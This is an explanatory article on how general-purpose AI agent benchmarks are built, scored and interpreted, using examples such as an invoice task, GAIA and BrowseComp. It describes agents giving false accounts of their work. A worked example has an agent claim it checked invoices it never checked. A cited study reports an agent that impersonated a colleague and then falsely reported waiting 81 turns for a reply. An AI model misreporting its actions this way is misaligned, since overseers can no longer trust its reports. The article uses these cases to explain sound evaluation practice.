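# Benchmarks for General-Purpose AI Agents

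## What an agent benchmark consists of

An agent benchmark consists of a standard set of multi-step tasks, software that runs an AI system on them, and a rule for scoring the results. The tasks resemble what people do at a computer, such as tracking down a fact across several websites, changing a customer's booking, or filling in a spreadsheet from invoices. A benchmark counts as general-purpose when its tasks span many such settings rather than a single field such as programming.

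An agent benchmark tests an agent, which is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions, see their results and continue until a task is done. On its own, a language model only turns text and images into more text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and limits, and it works in a loop. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as opening a file or clicking at a point on the screen. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details of the call. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the record of the run, and sends the record back to the model for its next action. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the company's coding agent, whose loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Harnesses also stop a run when it reaches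 a limit on steps, time or money.

By the time an agent writes its closing message, it has usually changed something, and the message may be the least important part of its output. OpenAI points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it leaves on the user's machine. Agents also work from a partial view. A screenshot shows a window or two and none of the files behind them, and most desktop harnesses drop older screenshots to save space.

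### One task, from instruction to score

A benchmark has five parts: tasks, an environment, a harness, a grader and a scoring rule. An invented office task shows what each part does.

A task is one instruction with a starting state and a rule for deciding success. In this example, the instruction is: "Enter the three March invoices in the payments sheet. If an invoice disagrees with its purchase order, mark the row 'hold' and write to the supplier." The starting state is a mailbox with the three invoices among forty other messages, a folder of purchase orders, and a sheet that already holds February's payments. The task includes one deliberate discrepancy, a furniture firm's invoice for twelve chairs when the order was for ten. The agent succeeds if it enters a correct row for each of the other two invoices, marks the furniture row "hold", sends the furniture firm a message explaining the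 difference, and leaves February's rows unchanged.

The environment is where the agent acts, here a virtual computer with a mail program, a folder and a spreadsheet. Messages sent from it are never delivered, so a mistaken one harms nobody, and a saved snapshot lets every run start from the same state. The agent harness gives the model screenshots, a mouse and keyboard, and at most 100 steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, the software that launches the runs, records every step and collects the grades.

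An attempt (also called a trial, rollout or trajectory) is one complete run of an agent on a task. Suppose that in one attempt the agent opens the three invoices and enters three amounts, but never looks at the order for the chairs. It then reports that all March invoices are entered and checked.

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. A short script can compare the spreadsheet with the correct amounts, but it would do badly at judging whether an email explains a discrepancy. A second language model therefore checks the sent email against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria (here, the right firm, the right item and both quantities). A person could also do this, but more slowly and at greater cost. None of these graders should rely on the agent's closing message. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may say at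 the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The invoice attempt met three of the five requirements, and its score depends on the scoring rule. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of desktop agents, gives a clear version of the two usual rules. Each criterion is a yes-or-no test with a weight. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. Its partial credit is the total weight of the criteria it passes divided by the total weight of all criteria. With equal weights, the invoice attempt counts as a failure but earns 0.6 in partial credit. If the task author gives the "hold" criterion, which the attempt failed, three times the weight of each of the others, the partial credit falls to 3/7, or about 0.43.

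Agents vary from run to run, so one attempt says little. Say the agent makes eight attempts and six meet every requirement. Its success rate, the share of attempts that do so, is 75%. Two further measures start from the same figure and point in opposite directions:

| Measure | Meaning | At 75% per attempt, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds | 98% |
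| pass^k | probability that all k attempts succeed | 42% |

Pass@k and pass^k both assume that the attempts are independent. Pass@k is the relevant measure when one good attempt is enough, such as when a clerk picks the best of three drafts. If a firm lets the agent pay suppliers unattended, every attempt has to succeed, so pass^k is more relevant. The benchmark then averages the results over all its tasks. Readers can interpret the score only if they also know the model, harness, step limit, measure and date.

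A question-and-answer test needs only a question, a reply and an answer key. Nothing carries over between questions, so a wrong answer to one does not affect the next. In the invoice task, each step starts from whatever the earlier steps left behind, so a mistake can affect later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

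Running such tests also costs more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that an attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks, or a little under two dollars each.

### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects them. Its chance of finishing the task is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of having made no errors falls below one half at step 69.

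The same arithmetic makes small improvements in step accuracy valuable. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes the 100-step task 90% of the time, and its success rate doesn't fall to 50% until tasks reach 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula, in which an agent with step accuracy p has success rate s on tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, but a one-step test would barely show the improvement.

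*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) extends the idea from steps to human working time. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and reports their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, the 50% time horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

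Real agents depart from this model in both directions. One error can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with number values and had them keep a running total, one word per turn, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written-out reasoning, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by the inserted errors.

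Repair has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of catching and fixing an existing error, about 60% survive. Because the parameters are invented, the model shows how much repair can matter but doesn't measure how often agents manage it.

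The best evidence on whether agents can recover from their own mistakes comes from Hu and colleagues (October 2026). GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of their 184 long desktop tasks from a clean start. The researchers then put agents back into their own failed runs, at or some steps after the decisive mistake, and let them continue without a hint. GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. No model mentioned the problem in more than 37.7% of cases. None of the six models recovered once the screenshot of the mistake was no longer among the 20 that the harness kept.

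The sample makes agents look worse at repair than they are, because it includes only mistakes that caused a run to fail, not those that an agent fixed before succeeding. GPT 5.5's figure is also based on only 69 situations from 27 failures. Still, the tasks averaged more than 60 steps, and an agent that never repaired anything would need about 99.7% reliability on each of 60 essential steps to reach an 85% success rate. High scores on long tasks can come from very reliable steps as well as from good recovery, and the success rate alone does not distinguish them.

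Agents seem to have some of the missing ability but not use it. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found that desktop agents seldom return to a sound earlier state on their own, but do so more than ten times as often when a separate recovery procedure gives them that state as the goal. The harness can also make agents more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a million-step run that broke the work into the smallest possible pieces and guarded against errors in each. That run is far longer than 99% reliability per step would allow, but the task divides more neatly than office work does.

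It is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate, because a new analysis of METR's data found that success fell more slowly on long tasks than a half-life predicts. In November, Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) showed that such curves cannot answer the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. If half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 1,000 minutes, average success is 47% at 100 minutes and 44% at 200, even though the failure rate within each task is constant. A single constant rate across all tasks would give 22% at 200 minutes, the square of 47%. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models and found that they did worse on the same opening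 steps when those steps belonged to a task twice as long. The figure of 37% over 100 steps is therefore a baseline for thinking about long tasks, but a poor prediction for any particular agent.

### From AgentBench to professional work

Before large language models, researchers tested language agents mainly in text adventure games, often with a fixed menu of actions. In August 2023, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) became the first systematic benchmark for language models as agents across many settings, with eight environments under one testing toolkit. Three involved code (an operating system, databases, a knowledge graph), three were games (a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, household chores described in text) and two were websites, for shopping and general browsing. The paper evaluated 27 models on 1,091 test tasks. GPT-4, the strongest, succeeded on 78% of the household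 chores, 42.4% of the operating-system tasks and 32% of the database tasks, and worked out 16.6% of the plot points in the puzzles. Most puzzle runs hit the turn limit.

Averaging such different numbers would have let the easy environments dominate, so Liu and colleagues first divided each score by the average score of all the models in that environment. GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 therefore meant that it scored roughly four times as high as the average model of 2023. It did not measure how much of the work GPT-4 could do. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, an October 2023 survey, called the testing of agents "in its infancy". Researchers still use AgentBench environments, for instance in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026).

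Most later benchmarks cover one kind of setting in more depth. GAIA consists of questions with short answers that the agent needs search and several other tools to find. WebArena provides working websites, and OSWorld provides a whole desktop computer. In tau-bench, a second language model plays the customer the agent has to serve. GDPval tasks require the agent to produce documents and other products that professionals deliver.

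### Who uses the scores

Developers use agent benchmarks to decide whether a change to a model or harness has helped. Anthropic describes teams without such tests finding out from user complaints that their agent has got worse, and taking weeks to try out a new model when teams with tests take days. A benchmark stops being useful for this once it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near its attainable maximum that it no longer separates them.

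Forecasters want a trend that lasts longer than any one test. The sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* include METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. A time horizon depends on a human baseline, which is the score or completion time of people who do the same tasks. A common way to put many benchmarks on one scale is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together.

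Governments also test models, partly to judge how dangerous they are. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until March 2026 on draft testing practices from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, mostly leaves agents to other documents because they raise extra questions about reliability, harness design and the set-up of the test environment.

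NIST also lists "procurers", or buyers, among those with a stake in its statistical work on AI tests. A firm choosing an agent for its accounts department cares about a score on three invented invoices only as evidence of how the agent would handle the firm's own. For that, the score must be free of contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. The test also needs high construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. An agent could score 75% on the invoice task and still do badly with the firm's own suppliers, who send scanned receipts, quote the wrong order numbers and answer questions a week late.

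## Deciding what a general agent benchmark should measure

Before writing tasks, benchmark designers have to decide which ability the score should measure and which tasks can represent it. A 75% success rate on invoice tasks could reflect skill at bookkeeping, operating a desktop computer, or noticing discrepancies between documents. The designers would add payroll and tax returns to measure bookkeeping, photo editing and calendar changes to measure desktop skills, or contracts and laboratory records to measure careful checking.

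The ability a benchmark is meant to measure also determines which failures should count. An agent that reads the purchase order correctly but clicks on the wrong cell should score lower on a test of desktop skills. A bookkeeping test might work better if the agent can edit the spreadsheet file directly, so that clicking doesn't affect the result.

A few hundred tasks can only sample the range of work a general agent might do. Benchmark makers therefore need a rule for choosing tasks and some evidence that performance on those tasks predicts performance on others.

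### How coding benchmarks differ

Many of the best-known agent benchmarks test programming. In SWE-bench, each task gives the agent the code of an open-source project and a report of a bug or missing feature. The grader then runs the project's tests, including those the developers added when they fixed the problem.

| | SWE-bench and similar coding benchmarks | General agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
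| What the agent works on | Text files | Screens, web pages, documents, databases, messages |
| What the grader uses | Unit tests that the project already has | Checks or rubrics written for the benchmark |
| What the agent has at the start | All the code and an issue description, ideally a complete one | Often only part of what it needs |
| What a mistake does | Changes a file, which the agent can restore | May send a message, spend money or delete a record |

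A language model reads a text file exactly, but it has to interpret a screenshot. An agent may therefore fail a desktop task because it misread the screen rather than because it planned poorly.

Missing information is a defect in a coding task, and an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro did find faulty tasks. In a general benchmark, a task may be meant to test how the agent handles missing information. The invoice instruction, for example, leaves out the fact that the furniture firm has billed for too many chairs. If a customer leaves out a booking number, the benchmark's makers need a simulated customer who can supply it and a grader that accepts a sensible question as a correct step.

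When an agent's actions can't be undone, the grader has to check for damage as well as for the requested result. A coding agent whose tests fail can restore the file and try again, but an agent that emails the wrong supplier can't take the email back. SWE-bench checks for damage in a limited way by rerunning tests that passed before the agent's edit.

Terminal benchmarks mix the two kinds. The agent types commands and reads text, as in a coding benchmark, but it controls a whole computer and can install software, stop programs or change settings. *Terminal-Bench* 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, human-written solution and tests (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026). SWE-bench is larger, with 2,294 tasks, because its makers could collect work that developers had already done and tested.

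Terminal tasks vary more in subject than in the kind of activity they require. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. SWE-bench had tasks in 3 of 23 job families, the desktop benchmark OSWorld in 7, and an earlier, 232-task version of Terminal-Bench in 9. Of 41 work skills, such as getting information or communicating with others, Terminal-Bench tasks used 12 and OSWorld tasks used 19.

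Coding benchmarks are still better than general ones in several ways. Their tasks come from work that somebody needed, their grading is less open to dispute, and anyone can rerun them offline at modest cost. Programming is also useful outside software, because an agent can write a script to sort invoices or analyse a survey. A team with a small budget may learn more from a reliable coding benchmark than from an unreliable general one, as long as it doesn't present the result as a measure of general ability.

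### Choosing which work to cover

Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. By their estimate, 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but those fields supplied only 1.4% and 0.3% of benchmark examples. They attribute this to benchmark makers favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. A language model sorted the examples and agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time, and the gaps are too wide for ordinary sorting errors to explain.

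Choosing tasks by occupation or share of GDP counteracts this bias, because the fields come from labour statistics rather than from what is easy to grade. OpenAI's GDPval draws on occupations in large industries. It has only 220 tasks, but they involve 11 job families and 24 skills, and no other benchmark among the 43 involves more of either.

Labour statistics describe what employers pay people to do, which may differ from what people want from agents. Benchmark designers who use these statistics must also choose whether to weight occupations by number of workers, which gives more weight to personal care, or by wages, which gives more to management. *JobBench* (2026) objects on different grounds to workplace benchmarks "scoped primarily by economic values, telling a replacement story", and aims instead to align agents' work with what people want.

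Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject occupational coverage for nearly the opposite reason. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the most capable models earn a high return, so a benchmark that tracks those models should concentrate there. GDPx covers eleven domains, including chip design, biology, finance and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. A follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), adds that for many tasks a top model is already not worth its price. This is a good point about where differences between top models matter.

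The benchmark's coverage depends on a revenue forecast, which is a weakness. If insurance turns out to be a large market for agents, the benchmark will have missed it. Even if the forecast is right, the score is of little use to a government department. Tasks in valuable domains can also be so hard that they barely separate the models. When GDPx launched, nearly every model scored zero on its finance and legal tasks.

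Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built *OmniaBench* from a taxonomy of what people use software for. They drew on app stores, product documents and industry classifications to list 90 domains and 354 subdomains, grouped under consumers, businesses and employees. For each subdomain, a web-search agent gathered facts about real products, and a language model helped turn them into a small simulated application with data and tools. For most tasks, software then picked a chain of tools in which later ones depend on earlier ones, and a model wrote a user request that would need the whole chain. Human annotators refined the results. The full set has 1,431 tasks, and a harder subset has 644.

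This method covers activities that aren't part of anyone's job, such as planning a holiday or managing personal finances, and a list of subdomains makes gaps easy to see. But a request written to fit a chain of tools may not resemble anything a user would ask for. The harder subset also has only one multi-turn task (one with a back-and-forth conversation) per subdomain, which is far too few to score a subdomain on its own.

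The results suggest that subject matter may not be the most important way to divide tasks. In tests from June and July 2026, with at most 200 tool calls per attempt, GLM-5.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro each completed 54.8% of the multi-turn tasks. On single-turn tasks, where the user gives the whole request at once, GLM-5.2 completed 69.0% and Doubao only 27.5%. Doubao's success rates for the consumer, business and employee groups all lay between 41% and 45%, so a breakdown by user group alone would not have shown its weakness on single-turn tasks.

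*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) instead divides tasks by cognitive skill. It presents 37 small grid-based games in six categories: navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalisation and coordination with other agents. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a strong hand-written program. The games need little outside knowledge, so a failure is easier to trace to a skill than a failure on a task such as preparing a tax return. Software can also generate unlimited new layouts, and the tasks can include hidden information and events outside the agent's control. Berseth contrasts this with environments such as SWE-bench, which he calls short and deterministic. Coding agents often take many steps, but the code does seldom change unless the agent changes it.

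The best agent differed by skill. A version of the small model Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 250,000 examples of correct play, led overall with 0.447 and came first in four categories. GPT-5 mini led in generalisation, and agents trained from scratch by trial and error led in coordination. But the skill labels may not each measure a single skill. Berseth calls them diagnostic groupings rather than a validated cognitive taxonomy. On the hard level of one planning game, about managing energy, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 76% of the time and GPT-5 mini 12%, while both nearly always solved another planning game. That difference would be surprising if "planning" were one skill. Before its training on the games, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 at best, below GPT-5 mini's 0.309, so its winning score mostly reflects practice on the test's own games and is weak evidence of how well it would do office work.

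### Is general agent capability one thing?

The choice of what to cover would hardly matter if every benchmark ranked models in the same order. Psychologists have long studied a similar question in people, whether those who do well on one test also do well on others. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. An agent could be built to do a hundred unrelated things well without any general ability behind them.

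Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

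Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four of them tested professional or agent work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two successors of tau-bench. Every pair correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. The four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

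Part of this agreement exists because developers improve many abilities from one year to the next, so scores for those abilities rise together in any table that mixes old and new models. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Removing the date trend lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero.

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the work benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the plain average did better. The extra factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so the information missing from a single average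 is real but doesn't reflect a separate ability for agent work.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests what the missing part might be. In a larger table with many missing scores, one general dimension captured about half the variance. A second, borderline-significant dimension weighted agent benchmarks such as OSWorld positively and vision tests and very hard maths negatively. The five highest-scoring models on this second dimension were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

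Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, and developers can only raise or lower it. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work to improve all of them. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. A dimension that follows one company's priorities is some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch AI considers it weak.

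Epoch AI's separate scores by domain show similar differences between companies. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes how a model's place on the general Epoch Capabilities Index is re-estimated from its maths or software benchmarks alone. A maths score of 170 means that the model does as well on maths tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 in general, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in general but 167 in software, so it was the better model for a software team even though Astra was better overall. These scores can't show whether models have improved faster at maths than at software, because the method ties every domain to the pace of the general index.

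Such profiles can change. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in most Claude models, but found that the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

Studies disagree about whether question-and-answer tests can replace agent tests. *PACE* (2026) argues that a well-chosen set of cheap questions could do so, because both kinds of test require abilities such as planning and checking. *APTBench* (2025) found mostly weak or negative correlations between tests of knowledge, maths and code writing and agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. Testing only models of similar strength could produce that result even if the abilities are related, because the rankings of such models often change from test to test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between knowledge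 scores and agent task success across 20 models, which is enough for a rough forecast but too low to replace an agent test. More knowledgeable models also tended to do worse on a test of harmful agent behaviour, so a high general score does not ensure that an agent will behave well.

Factor analysis can only detect abilities that the chosen tests measure and on which the chosen models differ. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, psychologists needed decades to assemble a sufficiently diverse set of tests for people, and one earlier study of language models found one factor while another found three. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single dominant factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and attributes it partly to excessive overlap between the tests.

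Current evidence suggests that a general score is a good guide to which of two models is stronger when they were released a year apart, but not to which of the current leading models suits a given job or whether any of them is good enough for it. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the top two models on Epoch's general index met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

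### How weights decide the ranking

When models have different strengths, their average scores over domains depend on how much each domain counts. Two models from the OmniaBench results of June and July 2026 show this. The scores are success rates in per cent on the 644-task subset, and the last column is the average when each group of users has a weight of one third.

| | Business (323 tasks) | Consumer (215 tasks) | Employee (106 tasks) | All tasks | Equal weights |
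|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7 | 60.5 | 48.1 | 58.5 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.2 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 56.6 |

Shen and colleagues weight every task equally, so the employee group counts for only 16% of the score and Claude Sonnet 5 leads by two points. Weighting the three groups equally instead puts GPT-5.5 just ahead, with the same task results.

Claude's lead in the weighted average is the sum of its lead in each group multiplied by that group's weight:

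lead = 2.5 × business weight + 7.5 × consumer weight − 10.4 × employee weight

If the business and consumer groups keep their relative sizes, the ranking reverses once employee tasks make up more than about 30% of the total. With half the weight on employee tasks and a quarter on each of the others, GPT-5.5 leads by 2.7 points. The employee gap is only 11 tasks out of 106 and could be partly luck. But even with perfectly measured scores, reweighting can reverse the order unless one model is at least as good in every domain.

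Benchmark makers often weight domains without meaning to, since a domain with twice as many tasks counts twice as much. Leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero. Kan and colleagues publish two GDPx leaderboards. One includes all domains, while the other gives partial credit and leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where some models' safety filters block their answers. They consider both defensible, because a buyer needs to know about refusals, while a researcher may want to know what the model could do without them.

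Benchmark makers can avoid imposing one set of weights by publishing each domain's score and number of tasks beside the average. Based on the table above, a company building a shopping assistant would choose Claude Sonnet 5, while a firm that wants help for its office staff would have reason to try GPT-5.5 first.

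## Writing questions with one checkable answer

The simplest way to test a general agent is to ask it a question that takes a lot of work to answer, and then grade only the answer. The agent may search the web, run code or open files in any order. Its answer is a name, a number or a short list, which the grader compares with an answer key.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) likens this to proof of work, in which a computer has to solve a laborious problem whose solution is easy to check. If an answer is nearly impossible to guess and appears nowhere in plain text, an agent that gets it right has probably done the work.

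### GAIA and its launch results

GAIA has 466 questions. Some come with a file, such as a spreadsheet, a photograph or a recording, and many require the agent to consult web pages. One of the easiest questions asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Mialon and colleagues published all the questions but kept the answers to 300 of them private for a public leaderboard. Developers can practise on the other 166.

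Each question has one of three difficulty levels, based roughly on how many steps and tools its writer needed to answer it. The table includes the results at launch in November 2023.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| Typical solution | At most one tool and 5 steps | Several tools, 5 to 10 steps | Any number of tools and steps |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
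| People's average time | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 choosing its own tools (AutoGPT) | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins about 15%. Both figures are somewhat inflated. The researchers picked GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question, and AutoGPT, a harness that let the model choose, did worse than GPT-4 without tools at Level 2. The human score covers only questions that at least one of two checkers had answered correctly, so it couldn't have fallen below 50%. Neither problem comes close to explaining the 77-point gap. Agents have since closed it. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* lists a June 2026 entry, built on several models including GPT-5, that scored 93.36%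 on the private questions.

### One question, step by step

A published Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The agent has to work out which member of the smaller-looking astronaut's NASA selection group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew. It then gives that person's last name and time in space in minutes.

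1. The agent finds the picture with a web browser. According to the caption by Nemiroff and Bonnell (2006), in *Apollo 12*, Pete Conrad took the photograph of Alan Bean on the Moon, and Conrad's reflection is visible in Bean's helmet. The smaller astronaut is therefore Conrad.
2. It looks up Conrad's group, the nine astronauts NASA selected in 1962. Bean joined with the next group, so an agent that confuses the two men will search the wrong list.
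3. It compares the nine astronauts' times in space. Elliot See never flew. Ed White flew only once, on Gemini 4 in 1965, for 4 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 12 seconds, and everyone else spent longer in space.
4. It converts White's time to minutes: 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876, with the 12 seconds rounded away.

GAIA's prompt tells agents to end with a marked final answer, which should be a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. A scoring program published by Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, compares this answer with the one in the answer key, such as "White; 5876".

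If the key is a number, the program removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and checks that the values are equal. If the key is text, the program ignores spaces, punctuation and capital letters. If the key contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits both answers at those marks, checks that they have the same number of parts, and compares the parts in order. For the astronaut question, this has the following results:

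| Agent's answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| white;5876.0 | Correct | Capitals, spaces and a zero decimal don't matter |
| Ed White; 5876 | Wrong | "edwhite" differs from "white" |
| White; 5876 minutes | Wrong | "5876 minutes" isn't a number |
| White; 5,876 | Wrong | The comma splits the answer into three parts |

The last result shows a flaw in the benchmark. The question tells agents to use commas as thousands separators, but an agent that does so gets no credit against the published key.

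### Matching answers that look different

GAIA's program compares numbers by value, so it treats "4" and "4.00" as the same answer, unlike the graders described in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). But it would still reject two correct answers that *PoTRE* (2026) lists as wrongly rejected by exact matching: "7/5" when the key has 1.4, and "Aspergillosis" when the key has the less specific "Fungal infection".

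Some newer benchmarks instead use a language model to judge whether the agent's answer agrees with the key. This works well when answers are short. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) tried different models as judges for *HyperBrowseComp*, a web-search benchmark in 13 languages, and scores changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Benchmark designers still have to decide how lenient the judge should be. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on investigating cyberattacks, can give credit for naming two internet addresses when only one is right, because security experts considered a shortlist of two useful. This is reasonable if an analyst will check both, but it also lets an agent raise its score by hedging, which requiring an exact match would prevent.

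### BrowseComp: starting from the answer

Most GAIA writers started with one or more sources and combined facts from them to reach an answer. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI researchers published in April 2025, uses the reverse method. *LakeQA* (2026) describes the writer as starting with a known fact and adding conditions to the question until that fact is the only answer.

Suppose a question writer chooses a forgotten novel as the answer. The novel came out in 1974, has 31 chapters, takes place on an island, and is by an author who trained as a doctor. If there are 100 million books and each condition holds for one in 100, a search on any single condition leaves a million candidates. Someone who already has the title can check all four conditions in a few minutes.

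By the same arithmetic, if the four conditions are independent, about one other book will satisfy them all by chance (100 million × 0.01⁴ = 1), and an agent that finds that book will be marked wrong. A fifth condition reduces the expected number of other matches to 0.01. Since the writer can't check every book, they can never be certain that the answer is unique. Reviewers of HyperBrowseComp questions ask for extra conditions that they call fingerprints, such as the exact number of cat illustrations in a book. An agent couldn't search for that number, but could use it to decide which of two candidates is right.

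BrowseComp's writers also had to show that their questions were hard. They tried up to five simple searches to check that the answer didn't turn up. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent failed, and that another person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes. This screening guaranteed low scores at launch, so those scores didn't measure how good the systems were at ordinary web research.

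The questions are hard for people too. In a test for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, and they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Eleven models using one shared harness did better in the same study, published in May 2026, averaging between 51.4% (DeepSeek v3.2) and 77.3% (Seed 2.0) over four attempts. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 at high effort with Perplexity's search engine and up to 25 search turns.

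Writers who start from the answer can produce questions that they couldn't solve themselves, and they can make a question harder by adding another step or choosing a more obscure fact. These questions are less realistic, though, because most research has no hidden answer that satisfies a list of clues. Someone choosing a supplier, for instance, needs a comparison and reasons. The format does match some real searches, such as when someone half-remembers a book or film and wants its name.

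Aji and colleagues call BrowseComp's questions trivia-like, but some of their own are even less like everyday use. One begins with a YouTuber's remark about a pavement in a truck-driving game. The agent has to find the real street, identify a bank nearby, and look up which of the bank's divisions had the second-highest operating profit in its 2010 pay report. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 31.68% of their questions in October 2026. Such a score is some evidence of how persistently and inventively an agent searches, but little evidence of whether it can write a useful market report.

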